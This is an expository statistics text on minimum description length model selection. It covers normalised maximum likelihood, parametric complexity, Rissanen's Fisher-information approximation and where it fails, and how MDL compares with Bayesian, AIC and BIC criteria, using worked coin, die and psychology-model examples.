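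Bayesian and MDL methods differ in what a prior means and in how to choose one. For many Bayesians, a prior expresses degrees of belief. Grünwald points out that this is awkward when the statistician knows that every hypothesis in the model is false, because the prior then assigns a total belief of one to something known to be untrue. He adds that some versions of Bayesianism, such as Bruno de Finetti's, avoid the problem. In MDL, a prior is a way to get short codes, and a good one keeps the worst-case regret small. By that standard, Jeffreys' prior is better than the uniform prior for ten tosses, with a largest regret of 2.50 bits against 3.46. MDL also allows codes that are not mixtures, including plug-in codes and normalised maximum likelihood, the code with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

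Prequential coding resembles cross-validation, in which a statistician fits a model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. Both methods score predictions on observations that were not used in the fit, so neither automatically favours the most complex model. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others, whereas a prequential code uses only the earlier ones. Cross-validation and Dawid's prequential approach can use any measure of error, but MDL uses log loss because it corresponds to code length.

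Leave-one-out losses do not add up to a code length, even when they are log losses. With the half-a-head rule, leave-one-out forecasts give each of the eight heads a probability of 0.75 and each of the two tails 0.15, for a total of 8.79 bits. This is less than the prequential code's 9.26 bits, but a receiver could not decode the message, because the forecasts depend on tosses that have yet to arrive. If L is the leave-one-out total for a sequence, the sum of 2^(−L) over all 1,024 possible sequences is 2.08, more than twice the Kraft inequality's limit of 1. Each leave-one-out forecast uses nine tosses, so the total omits the extra loss from forecasting with only a few observations, which is part of the ½ log2 n penalty in a prequential code.

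## What is normalised maximum likelihood, and how is it computed?

The two-part code for ten coin tosses uses only 0.42 of the total share that the Kraft inequality allows. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code uses the rest by dividing every codeword's share by 0.42, which brings the total to one. This shortens every message by 1.24 bits, so a sequence with eight heads takes 9.44 bits instead of 10.68. The NML code has a smaller worst-case regret than any other code for the biased-coin model.

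### The smallest worst-case regret

Yuri Shtarkov, a Soviet information theorist, solved the general problem in 1987. A sender has to choose a code before seeing the data, and an opponent then picks the data set on which that code has the largest regret. The sender wants the distribution q that achieves

min over q of max over x of [log2 p(x | θ̂x) − log2 q(x)],

where x can be any data set of size n and θ̂x is the maximum likelihood estimate for x. Shtarkov's solution is

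p_NML(x) = p(x | θ̂x) / C, with C = Σ p(y | θ̂y), summing over all data sets y of size n.

The numerator's values usually add up to more than one over all data sets, because the hypothesis that maximises the likelihood differs between data sets. Dividing by C makes them add up to one, so the result is a probability distribution.

The NML probability of any data set is its best likelihood divided by C, so the regret is log2 C on every data set. The probabilities of any other distribution q also add up to one, so q must give at least one data set less probability than NML does. Its regret on that data set is greater than log2 C, so q has a greater worst-case regret than NML.

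The argument makes no assumption about how the data arise. *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Myung, Navarro and Pitt, 2006) describes a later version by Rissanen, in which the opponent picks a distribution and draws the data from it at random. NML is still the solution, because a regret that is the same for all data sets has the same average under every distribution. According to Grünwald and Roos, Rissanen came to see NML as the purest form of MDL and other universal codes as substitutes when NML is too hard to compute.

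### Parametric complexity

The logarithm of C is the parametric complexity of the model, or COMP. The code length of the data under NML is their stochastic complexity:

−log2 p(x | θ̂x) + COMP.

The first term measures lack of fit. The second depends only on the model and on which data sets are possible, so it doesn't change with the observed data. Under this version of MDL, we choose the model with the smallest sum. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) defines COMP as the smallest constant that can be added to the maximum likelihood code lengths to make them satisfy the Kraft inequality. The extra length is needed because θ̂ is chosen after seeing the data.

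COMP also measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many data sets a model can fit well. The fair coin is a single distribution, so its probabilities add up to C = 1 and its COMP is zero. If a model has M hypotheses, each predicting a different data set with certainty, then C = M and COMP is log2 M, the number of bits needed to identify which data set occurred. A model with one such hypothesis for each of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses always fits perfectly, but its COMP is 10 bits, so it doesn't compress the data.

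Most models fit some data sets better than others, and C is the sum, over all data sets, of the probability that each one's best hypothesis gives it. For the biased coin, we can group the sequences by their number of heads. Each group then contributes its number of sequences times the maximum likelihood of each sequence. The rows for zero to four heads are omitted because they mirror the ones shown here.

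| Heads | Sequences | Added to C | Lack of fit (bits) | NML code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 0.246 | 10.00 | 12.22 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.251 | 9.71 | 11.93 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.267 | 8.81 | 11.03 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.302 | 7.22 | 9.44 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.387 | 4.69 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 2.22 |

The total is C = 4.66, so COMP is 2.22 bits. This total is equivalent to predicting 4.66 sequences perfectly. Ten heads (under θ = 1) and ten tails (under θ = 0) are predicted perfectly and each contribute 1. The other 1,022 sequences together contribute only 2.66.

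The fair-coin model encodes any sequence of ten flips in 10 bits. The biased-coin model encodes a sequence with eight heads in 9.44 bits, so MDL now selects it, though by only 0.56 bits. With seven heads, the biased-coin model needs 11.03 bits, so MDL selects the fair-coin model.

NML does not give the shortest code for every data set. Its regret is 2.22 bits for every sequence of ten tosses, while mixture codes have lower regret on balanced sequences and higher regret on extreme ones. At five heads, the regret is 1.44 bits for the mixture with a uniform prior and 2.02 for the one with Jeffreys' prior. At ten heads, these rise to 3.46 and 2.50. NML assigns a probability of 0.21 to ten heads and the same to ten tails, which no single value of θ could do, but these probabilities do not mean that such runs are expected.

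Two models with one parameter each can differ in COMP. In one such model, the parameter is the number of heads itself, and all arrangements of that number are equally likely. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (Giuffrida, Squartini and colleagues, 2024) shows that the COMP of this kind of model is the logarithm of the number of possible counts, which for ten tosses is log2 11 = 3.46 bits. The model's NML code sends the count and then the arrangement, so eight heads take 8.95 bits, less than under the biased coin. For ten heads, both models fit perfectly, and the biased coin's code is 1.24 bits shorter because its COMP is smaller.

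Giuffrida and colleagues compared models of these two kinds for large tables of 0s and 1s, such as records of links in a network. When the models constrain only the total number of 1s, the difference in code length per row shrinks to zero as the table grows, but it persists when they constrain each row's total. The more flexible model can still give the shorter code length if its better fit outweighs its larger COMP.

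### Computing the normalising sum

The sum in C covers every possible data set, including those that did not occur. Ten throws of a die have about 60 million possible outcomes. Grouping them by how often each face appears reduces these to 3,003 groups, but 1,000 throws still give more than eight trillion.

Petri Kontkanen and Petri Myllymäki found a much faster method in 2007, which Kontkanen (2009) explains in *Computationally Efficient Methods for MDL-Optimal Density Estimation and Data Clustering*. Let C(K) be the normalising sum for n observations of a variable with K possible values, where the model allows any probabilities for these values. Then

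C(K + 2) = C(K + 1) + (n/K) · C(K).

With one possible value, C(1) = 1. With two, C(2) is the coin's sum, which has only n + 1 terms. For ten throws of a die, the recursion starts from C(1) = 1 and C(2) = 4.66 and gives 14.66, 37.96, 86.83 and 181.73. The last value, C(6), gives a COMP of 7.51 bits. The computation time grows in proportion to n + K. An earlier method took time proportional to n², and a faster one based on Fourier transforms was prone to severe rounding errors. Mononen and Myllymäki, in *Computing the Multinomial Stochastic Complexity in Sub-Linear Time*, reduced the time further by computing the sum only to a fixed precision.

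For ten observations, the penalty (k/2) log2 n gives 1.66 bits for the coin, which is below the exact value, and 8.30 bits for the die, which is above it. Kontkanen found that the penalty rapidly becomes less accurate as the number of possible values rises.

Myung and colleagues used the exact sums on a psychology experiment in which participants learned to sort eight objects into two categories, using six types of sorting rule. For each type, a learning curve recorded the error rate in 16 successive blocks of 640 responses. Psychologists had judged by eye that types 3, 4 and 5 were about equally hard and that the others differed. Myung and colleagues treated each way of grouping the curves as a model, in which curves in the same group share their 16 error probabilities. The responses are independent under these models, so C is a product of coin sums and COMP is the sum of their logarithms.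 The table gives the results for three of the groupings, converted to bits.

| Grouping of the six types | Lack of fit | COMP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together; 3, 4 and 5 together; 6 | 21,311 | 267 | 21,578 |
| 1; 2; 3, 4 and 5 together; 6 | 21,059 | 342 | 21,401 |
| All six separate | 20,945 | 495 | 21,440 |

Compared with the middle grouping, separating all the curves improves the fit by 114 bits but raises COMP by 153 bits. The middle grouping has the shortest total description length and matches the psychologists' judgement.

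### Networks of variables and continuous data

Exact sums are harder to compute when many variables depend on each other. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependencies, with arrows to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. *NML Computation Algorithms for Tree-Structured Multinomial Bayesian Networks* (Kontkanen, Wettig and Myllymäki, 2008) extends the fast algorithms to tree-shaped networks, but the running time of such algorithms grows exponentially with the number of values each variable can take.

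Grünwald and Roos describe factorised NML, a shortcut by Tomi Silander and colleagues. It splits the observations of each variable according to the values of its parents and normalises each part separately, so each part needs only the sum for a single variable. The total score has one term per variable, so a program searching for the best network can change one variable's parents and recompute only that term.

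The separate normalisation can give equivalent networks different scores. Suppose we observe two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, ten times, and X is "yes" five times while Y is "yes" eight times. An arrow from X to Y allows exactly the same joint distributions as an arrow from Y to X, so the two networks fit equally well. In both, the penalty for the parent is 2.22 bits. If X is the parent, the observations of Y are split into two groups of five, which adds a penalty of 3.62 bits. If Y is the parent, the observations of X are split into groups of eight and two, which adds only 3.41 bits. The network with the arrow from Y to X therefore gets the better score. Silander and colleagues removed this defect in 2018 with a score called quotient NML.

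According to Grünwald and Roos, these NML-based scores performed robustly on simulated and real data. The usual Bayesian scores were much more sensitive and failed when their prior poorly matched the source of the data. The NML-based scores came close to Bayesian scores whose priors had been adapted to the source.

For continuous data, C is an integral over all possible data sets. With 100 observations of two quantities each, the integral has 200 dimensions. A standard way to reduce this number is to group the data sets by their estimate θ̂. In the coin example, the row for eight heads adds 0.302 to C, which is the probability of getting θ̂ = 0.8 when θ is 0.8. The continuous counterpart is the probability density of θ̂ at θ when θ is the true value, and integrating it over θ should give C. This integral has only as many dimensions as the model has parameters.

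Researchers used this formula for years without a valid proof for continuous data. The data sets that share one exact value of θ̂ have zero volume, so adding up their contributions directly gives zero. Suzuki and colleagues proved the formula in 2024 with a theorem from geometry that corrects for how quickly θ̂ changes as the data change. *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (Suzuki and Yamanishi, 2018) uses a different method to obtain explicit results for several common continuous models, including the normal distribution. The two methods agree for exponential distributions.

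### When the complexity is infinite

Suppose we take n measurements of an unknown quantity θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation one. The estimate θ̂ is the average measurement, and its density at the true value is √(n/2π), whatever that value is. Integrating this constant over all real numbers gives infinity, so NML does not exist. Wherever the measurements lie, some θ fits them equally well, and no code can keep its regret below a fixed bound for all possible data. The same problem affects most standard models for data without an upper or lower limit.

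We can make C finite by requiring θ to lie in an interval of length R. In this example, C becomes R√(n/2π) + 1, where the 1 comes from data whose average falls outside the interval. For ten measurements, COMP is 3.77 bits if R is 10 and 10.30 bits if R is 1,000. Grünwald and Roos consider this solution unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries. The sender could instead state the range as part of the message, which Grünwald calls meta-two-part coding, but would then have to invent a code for ranges.

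A more general repair puts a weight v(θ) on the parameter values. The code becomes

p(x) = max over θ of [p(x | θ) v(θ)] / C_v,

where C_v is the sum or integral of the numerator over all data sets. Grünwald and Roos call v a luckiness function, because it determines for which data the code will be short. It can be any non-negative function that makes C_v finite, and setting v = 1 everywhere gives ordinary NML. If v is a probability distribution on a grid of values, the numerator is the two-part code's probability, so NML also includes a completed version of that code.

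For the ten measurements, take v(θ) = exp(−θ²/200), which is close to one when θ is near zero and falls off over a distance of about 10. The logarithm of C_v is then 4.98 bits. Compared with the best-fitting θ, the code needs 4.98 extra bits if the average measurement is 0, 5.7 if it is 10 and 23 if it is 50. The sender is lucky if the data fall near zero, because the message is then short. Data far from zero can still be encoded, but the number of extra bits no longer has an upper limit.

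A luckiness function resembles a Bayesian prior, and choosing one often involves judgement, but it need not have a finite total or express a belief. For example, a statistician might give a simple model a large weight in the hope that it will predict well from a small sample, while being almost certain that a more complex model will do better with more data. Grünwald and Roos argue that a Bayesian could not interpret a prior this way, because a large prior probability means that the model is likely to be true, or at least the best basis for prediction.

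The weights can also come from the first few observations. The sender transmits these observations in the same way for every model and sets v(θ) to their probability under θ. C_v is then finite for the remaining observations in many models, and the estimate that maximises the weighted likelihood is the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate from all the data. Grünwald recommends this method as the default when ordinary COMP is infinite.

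For curves with Gaussian noise of known spread, this conditional NML code is the same as the mixture code with a flat prior, so it also selects the straight line in the six-point example. Its code lengths also depend on which observations come first.

### Data that never occurred

C depends on the whole set of possible data, and therefore on how the experimenter planned to collect them. Suppose a coin gives seven heads in ten tosses, so that the likelihood is θ^7 (1 − θ)^3 under either of two plans. If the plan was to toss the coin ten times, the NML code length is 11.03 bits. If the plan was to keep tossing until the seventh head, the experiment could have lasted any number of tosses from seven up. Sequences that end on toss N add about 1.04/N to C when N is large. The sum of 1/N over all N is infinite, so the NML code does not exist under the second plan.

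Wallace and Dowe, in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999), object that this violates the likelihood principle, according to which data provide information about θ only through the likelihood function. In their example, a laboratory plans to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, whichever comes first, and gets its 100th success on trial 469. An assistant then discovers that the equipment would have broken down after 500 trials. The experiment ended before that point, but the 500-trial limit changes the set of possible data and hence the stochastic complexity, and they ask which value is correct. They also call restricting the parameter range "arbitrary and distasteful", since different restrictions give different results.

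The change is modest in their example, although they call it substantial. Lowering the limit from 3,000 trials to 500 reduces C from about 27.7 to 20.4, and COMP from 4.79 to 4.35 bits. By comparison, using the best-fitting success rate instead of one half saves 118 bits. A difference of 0.44 bits could still change which model is selected when the scores are very close, as they were for the line and the parabola, which differed by only 0.06 bits under the two-part criterion. Without any limit on the number of trials, COMP is infinite.

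One reply is that a code must be ready before the data arrive, so a sender who wants to limit worst-case regret must reserve codewords for every possible outcome, and the same holds for a forecaster. Myung and colleagues report Grünwald's view that it is not obvious that the stopping rule should be irrelevant, because MDL concerns data sent in sequence over a channel. NML forecasts depend on the planned sample size even in simple cases. Grünwald and Roos calculate that the probability of heads on the first two tosses of a coin is 0.400 if it will be tossed twice and 0.397 if it will be tossed three times.

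This reply explains why the best code depends on the plan, but not why the plan should affect what we infer about the coin from seven heads in ten tosses. Myung and colleagues do not resolve the dispute. Wallace and Dowe concede that minimum message length also violates the principle, though they consider the violations insignificant in size.

A mixture code's lengths don't depend on the plan for when to stop tossing if the sender uses the same prior under every plan. Jeffreys' prior does not qualify, because it depends on which data the plan allows, and it integrates to infinity when the plan is to toss until a set number of heads. With a uniform prior, seven heads in ten tosses take 10.37 bits under both plans. However, the worst-case regret for ten planned tosses is then 3.46 bits, compared with 2.22 for normalised maximum likelihood.

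## What does the Fisher-information term measure?

For most models, nobody can compute the normalising sum exactly. Rissanen found a way around this in *Fisher Information and Stochastic Complexity* (1996). In large samples, an integral over the parameters can replace the sum:

COMP = (k/2) log2(n/2π) + log2 ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ + a remainder that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of one observation changes as θ moves. I(θ) is a k-by-k matrix with determinant det I(θ), or a single number when k = 1. The part that contains n is the usual penalty (k/2) log2 n, minus 1.33 bits per parameter. The integral doesn't grow with n. It depends on the form of the model's equations and the range of the parameters, neither of which affects the BIC penalty.

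### Where the formula comes from

In the two-part code, the best grid step depended on J, the curvature per observation at the best-fitting value. Fisher information is the curvature to expect on average if θ itself generates the data:

I(θ) = expected value of −d² ln p(x | θ)/dθ².

For a coin, a head contributes 1/θ² and a tail 1/(1 − θ)². Weighting these by their probabilities gives I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and 101 when θ = 0.01.

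The derivation starts from the integral for C over parameter values, whose integrand is the density of the estimate θ̂ at θ when θ is the true value. By the central limit theorem, θ̂ is roughly Gaussian in large samples, with mean θ and variance 1/(nI(θ)). A Gaussian with variance s² has a peak density of 1/√(2πs²), which here is √(nI(θ)/2π). Integrating over θ gives

C ≈ √(n/2π) ∫ √I(θ) dθ,

and the logarithm of this is Rissanen's formula for one parameter. With k parameters, the peak density is (n/2π)^(k/2) √(det I(θ)). For Gaussian measurements with a standard deviation of one, I(θ) is 1 everywhere. If θ lies in an interval of length R, the formula therefore gives C ≈ R√(n/2π), one less than the exact value.

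Rissanen's main condition is that the maximum likelihood estimates obey the central limit theorem. Grünwald more specifically requires the integral to be finite and θ̂ to stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the parameter range as the data accumulate. It is also enough for the model to be an exponential family, a class that includes the coin, the Gaussian and the Poisson distribution. Some other models, such as Markov chains, behave enough like exponential families in large samples for the formula to hold.

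According to Grünwald and Roos, Suzuki and Yamanishi extended the formula in 2018 to codes with a luckiness function v(θ), which multiplies √(det I(θ)) inside the integral. For the ten Gaussian measurements with v(θ) = exp(−θ²/200), the extended formula gives 4.98 bits, which matches the exact calculation to two decimal places. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) gives the first few terms of the remainder. These depend on the Fisher information and on cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's spread, skewness and finer details of shape.

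### Checking the formula on coins and dice

For the coin, the integral of 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) from 0 to 1 is π, so C is about √(πn/2). A die with unknown probabilities for its six faces has five free parameters, and its integral is π³/2, or about 15.5. We can compare both approximations with the exact sums:

| Model | Observations | (k/2) log2 n | Rissanen's formula | Exact COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
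| Coin | 10 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Coin | 100 | 3.32 | 3.65 | 3.72 |
| Coin | 1,000 | 4.98 | 5.31 | 5.33 |
| Die | 10 | 8.30 | 5.63 | 7.51 |
| Die | 100 | 16.61 | 13.94 | 14.54 |
| Die | 1,000 | 24.91 | 22.24 | 22.43 |

The exact C for the coin exceeds the approximation by about 0.7 at all three sample sizes, so the error in the logarithm shrinks as C grows. The shortfall comes from the ends of the range, where the Gaussian approximation fails. Ten heads in ten tosses add 1 to the exact sum, while the approximation gives only 0.57 for all values of θ above 0.95. For eight heads, the approximate code length is 7.22 + 1.99 = 9.21 bits, which is still shorter than the fair coin's 10 bits.

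With only ten throws of the die to estimate five parameters, Rissanen's formula is 1.9 bits too low, and even the plain penalty is more accurate. Grünwald cites work by Foster and Stine showing that the formula is generally valid only if the number of parameters, k, is much smaller than the number of observations, n.

### Counting the distributions that data can tell apart

Grünwald proves that for a finite model, C is the number of hypotheses minus the sum of their probabilities of being mistaken for one another. A hypothesis is mistaken for another when the data it produces fit the other one better. For example, a model might contain three coins, with θ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In ten tosses, the fair coin has a 34% chance of being mistaken for one of the biased coins, and each biased coin has a 12% chance of being mistaken for another coin. C is therefore 2.41 rather than 3. With 100 tosses,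 mistakes are rare and C is above 2.99.

When θ can take any value from 0 to 1, the model contains infinitely many distributions, but n observations can distinguish only a limited number of them. The estimate θ̂ has a standard error of 1/√(nI(θ)). The formula for C in effect divides the range of θ into stretches about 2.5 standard errors wide and counts one distribution for each. For 1,000 tosses, the count is about 40.

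With 1,000 tosses, these stretches are about 0.040 wide near θ = 0.5 but only 0.008 wide near θ = 0.01. Coins with θ = 0.50 and θ = 0.52 are hard to tell apart, because they produce about 500 and 520 heads and each count typically varies by 16. Coins with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.03 differ by the same amount in θ but are easier to tell apart, because they produce about 10 and 30 heads and these counts typically vary by only 3 and 5.

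We can therefore treat √I(θ) dθ as a distance between neighbouring distributions. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions* (Balasubramanian, 1996) derives this distance from the theory of hypothesis testing. Each distribution is a point, and a model is a curve or surface in the space of all distributions. The integral in Rissanen's formula is the length of the curve if the model has one parameter, or the volume of the surface if it has more. The possible coins, for example, form a quarter of a circle of radius 2, an arc of length π.

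The volume does not depend on how we label the points. If we describe a coin by its odds, θ/(1 − θ), the Fisher information changes but the length of the curve is still π. Rissanen's 1983 code for parameters lacked this property. The volume does depend on the range of the parameters, since a longer piece of the curve contains more distributions.

In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues express the approximate COMP as the logarithm of a ratio of two volumes. The numerator is the volume of the whole model. The denominator, (2π/n)^(k/2), is the volume of the small region of good fit around θ̂. This region also set the penalty in the two-part and Bayesian derivations. The penalty is large when the region is a small fraction of the model's volume, because most of the model's distinguishable distributions then fit the data poorly.

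### Equal numbers of parameters, unequal complexity

Suppose we suspect that a coin favours heads and restrict θ to values from 0.5 to 1. The model still has one parameter, so BIC gives it the same penalty as before. But its curve is half as long, so Rissanen's formula lowers the penalty by one bit. The exact COMP for ten tosses falls by 0.72 bits, from 2.22 to 1.50, so encoding a sequence with eight heads takes 8.72 bits instead of 9.44.

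Two models can also differ because of the form of their equations. The standard example comes from psychophysics, which studies how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of the stimulus. If x is the intensity of a light and y is its perceived brightness, two classic laws are

Fechner: y = a ln(x + b) + noise

Stevens: y = a x^b + noise.

Each law has two parameters, a and b. When a is positive, Fechner's curves always flatten out as the light gets stronger. Stevens' curves flatten out if b is less than 1, are straight if b is 1 and steepen if b is greater than 1, so they can fit more kinds of data.

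Grünwald reports that Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt calculated the difference in complexity in 2000. They assumed Gaussian noise with a variance of one, and allowed b to range from 0 to 3 in Stevens' law and over all positive numbers in Fechner's. The range of a contributes the same factor to both integrals, so it cancels in the comparison. The natural logarithm of the integral is 3.8 larger for Stevens' law, a difference of 5.5 bits, so Stevens' law contains about 45 times as many distinguishable distributions as Fechner's.

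The two laws have the same number of parameters, so this difference is 5.5 bits at every sample size. BIC chooses whichever law fits better, whereas MDL with Rissanen's formula chooses Stevens' law only if it improves the fit by more than 5.5 bits. The difference depends partly on the upper limit of 3 on b, and a higher limit would make Stevens' law even more complex.

Myung and colleagues tested whether the extra term helps to identify the model that generated the data. They simulated experiments in which people combine two cues, such as a sound and a lip movement, to categorise a stimulus. In the linear integration model, the probability of choosing a category is the average of the support from each cue, (θ + λ)/2, where θ and λ are the support from the two cues. In the fuzzy logical model, the probability is θλ/(θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)), so two cues that agree can reinforce each other. If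 each cue provides support of 0.9, the linear model gives a probability of 0.9 and the fuzzy logical model gives 0.99.

Both models have the same number of parameters, but the fuzzy logical model has about 6,248 times as many distinguishable distributions as the linear model, a difference of 12.6 bits. The table shows how often each method chose the wrong model. Akaike's criterion and BIC share a column because they always choose the same model when the numbers of parameters are equal.

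| Source of the data | Sample size | Akaike's criterion and BIC | MDL with Rissanen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 51% | 0% |
| Fuzzy logical | 20 | 0% | 11% |
| Linear | 150 | 17% | 0% |
| Fuzzy logical | 150 | 0% | 0% |

In the smaller samples, choosing by fit alone was no better than chance when the data came from the linear model. The complexity term eliminated those errors but caused some in the other direction. In a second comparison, between two models of how people learn categories, one model had only 1.8 times as many distinguishable distributions as the other. At a sample size of 20, MDL reduced errors on data from the simpler model from 15% to 7% but raised errors on data from the more complex model from 2% to 4%. At a sample size of 150, the methods performed equally well. In all these simulations, one of the two candidate models had generated the data.

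### Why Jeffreys' prior gives nearly the same code

Jeffreys' general rule is to make the prior density proportional to √(det I(θ)). For the coin, this gives the prior that produces the half-a-head forecasting rule. In geometric terms, the prior gives equal weight to equal volumes, and so equal weight to each distinguishable distribution.

We can see why this prior suits worst-case coding from the regret of a mixture code. For exponential families and large samples, the regret with a prior density w(θ) is approximately

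(k/2) log2(n/2π) + ½ log2 det I(θ̂) − log2 w(θ̂).

With a uniform prior, the regret changes with θ̂ because the Fisher information does. Jeffreys' prior exactly cancels this change by putting more weight where the Fisher information is high. Substituting w(θ) = √(det I(θ)) / ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ gives Rissanen's formula for COMP. *Theory as data compression* (2026) concludes that choosing a model by this formula agrees in large samples with choosing by Bayes factors under Jeffreys' prior.

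The agreement holds only if θ̂ stays away from the edge of the parameter range. If every toss is a head, the mixture's regret stays about half a bit above the formula's value no matter how long the sequence is.

Grünwald gives another exception, for models that are not exponential families. If no distribution in such a model generated the data, the curvature at θ̂ may not converge to the Fisher information, and the mixture and NML code lengths can differ by a constant even for large n. Jeffreys' prior also cannot be normalised when the model's volume is infinite, as it is for a Gaussian with an unrestricted mean.

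### When the approximation ranks models wrongly

The volume term matters most in small samples, before the part that grows with n outweighs it, but the approximation is also least reliable there. Grünwald notes that experiments suggest the approximation is already reasonably accurate in small samples for exponential families, Markov chains and regression models such as Stevens' and Fechner's laws, but not for models in general.

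The formula can fail badly for a coin whose θ must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. This model contains the fair coin, so it must be at least as complex. Its curve is only 0.04 long, and for ten tosses the formula gives a complexity of −4.3 bits. The exact value is 0.07 bits, and the fair coin's is zero. The formula ranks the two models correctly only after about 3,900 tosses.

The same thing happens with models that researchers use. *A Note on the Applied Use of MDL Approximations* (Navarro, 2004) compares two models of how the probability of recalling a word falls with time t. The exponential model is a·exp(−bt), and the strength-resistance model is a·exp(−b·t^w), with w between 0 and 1. The exponential model is the special case where w is 1, so the strength-resistance model has the greater exact COMP at every sample size. But the strength-resistance model's volume is only 0.44, compared with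 8.08 for the exponential model. With 100 observations, Rissanen's formula gives the exponential model a penalty of 7.0 bits and the strength-resistance model a penalty of only 4.8 bits.

The larger model also fits any data at least as well, so the formula would select it whatever the participants remembered. The formula ranks the models correctly only with about 2,096 observations or more, and none of the 77 data sets that Navarro and colleagues had collected was that large. Navarro traces the error to the shape of the larger model, which is very thin in the direction that w adds. The region of good fit sticks out of the model on both sides, "like a marble embedded in a sheet of paper". The formula uses the volume of the whole region, although most of it lies outside the model.

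Navarro recommends checking that the region's volume, (2π/n)^(k/2), is smaller than the model's before using the formula, while warning that passing the check is no guarantee. For the strength-resistance model, the region becomes smaller than the model at 11 observations, far short of the number needed for a correct ranking. Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, provide a stricter test. They calculate the sample size at which the formula gives two models the same complexity:

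N′ = 2π (V1/V2)^(2/(k2 − k1)),

where V1 and V2 are the volumes of the models and k2 is larger than k1. If the exact complexities of the models have the same order at every sample size, as they always do when one model contains the other, then the formula reverses that order below N′.

Heck and colleagues applied the test to models of how people remember the source of information, such as which of two people said a word. N′ was 292 when half of the test items were new, and 1,393 when only 5% were. A published study of patients with mania had 240 observations in each group, so the approximation would have selected the more complex model regardless of the patients' answers. For models of how people remember which social group a speaker belonged to, N′ was at least 2,568, more than the 1,920 observations in each of three published experiments.

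A sample above N′ guarantees that the penalties are in the right order, but not that they are accurate. In a comparison of two decision strategies, N′ was 80, yet the formula still substantially underestimated the complexity of one strategy at the largest sample sizes Heck and colleagues examined. Models with equal numbers of parameters have no N′, because the difference between their approximate penalties does not change with sample size.

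More data do not help if the Fisher matrix is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. Suppose a fraction w of the measurements comes from one group and the rest from another, each with its own Gaussian mean. If the two means are equal, changing w does not change the distribution, so no number of observations can determine w. The estimates are then not approximately Gaussian, and the hypotheses that fit well lie along a line instead of in a small region around one point. This invalidates both the volume term and the derivation of ½ log2 n bits per parameter, and a number called the learning coefficient has to replace k/2 in the penalty.

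## Does MDL find the true model or the best predictor?

Model selection can aim to identify the smallest model that contains the distribution that generated the data, or to predict new data as accurately as possible from the available sample. A method is consistent if its probability of identifying that smallest model approaches one as the sample grows.

The two aims can conflict because a true model may predict worse than a false one. Suppose measurements have a true mean of 0.1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one. A false model that fixes the mean at zero has a squared error of 0.01 in the mean. A true model that estimates the mean from n measurements has an expected squared error of 1/n, so it predicts worse until n reaches 100.

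Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, point out that many researchers are not purely seeking either the true model or the best predictor. A psychologist studying how reaction times depend on age and gender, for example, mostly wants insight into the structure of the data. For this purpose, consistency and good prediction are both sanity checks, and a method that passes both is preferable.

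### When MDL finds the true model

MDL is consistent when the list of candidate models is finite and the models are well behaved. If a smaller model contains the true distribution, each extra parameter improves the fit by only 0.72 bits on average, however large the sample, while the penalty for that parameter grows with the sample. If the true distribution lies outside the smaller model, that model's worse fit eventually outweighs the larger model's extra penalty.

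For an infinite list of models, such as Markov chains of every order, the standard theorem covers mixture codes and requires any two of the mixtures to be mutually singular. This means that some set of infinite sequences has probability one under the first mixture and zero under the second. The fair coin and the biased-coin mixture with a uniform prior meet this condition. The frequency of heads converges to ½ with probability one under the fair coin, but with probability zero under the mixture, because the prior gives no weight to any single value of θ.

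The theorem guarantees that MDL eventually selects the right model, unless the true distribution belongs to a set with zero total prior weight in that model. If we draw θ from the prior and then draw the data using θ, the data come from the mixture, and singularity ensures that MDL eventually selects the right model with probability one. The values of θ for which MDL fails must therefore have zero total prior weight.

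The exceptions can include very simple distributions. Suppose a fair coin is tossed a billion times and the candidates are Markov chains of every order, each with Jeffreys' prior. The order 0 code takes about 15.5 bits more than a billion, including one bit to state the order. The order 63 code applies the half-a-head rule separately after each history of 63 tosses. The same history is unlikely to occur twice, so every forecast is ½ and every toss takes exactly one bit. Stating the order adds 13 bits with the simple integer code, so order 63 usually gives a shorter total than order 0. More data do not reverse this, because the number of bits needed to learn θ grows like ½ log2 n, while the number needed to state a sufficiently high order grows only like 2 log2 log2 n.

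The selected model is far too large, but its forecasts are perfect. BIC avoids selecting it because its penalty counts all 2^63 parameters of the larger chain. Limiting the order would also prevent the error.

### Akaike's criterion

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is designed for prediction. Its penalty of k, the number of fitted parameters, estimates the generalisation gap under log loss, measured in natural logarithms. In large samples, fitting the parameters lowers the loss on the training data by about k/2 compared with the true distribution. Errors in the estimates raise the loss on n new observations by about k/2, so the expected gap is about k.

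Because this penalty doesn't grow with n, AIC is not consistent. When the coin is fair, AIC selects the biased-coin model in about 16% of large samples, regardless of their size. BIC selects it about 3% of the time with 100 tosses, 0.9% with 1,000 and 0.02% with a million.

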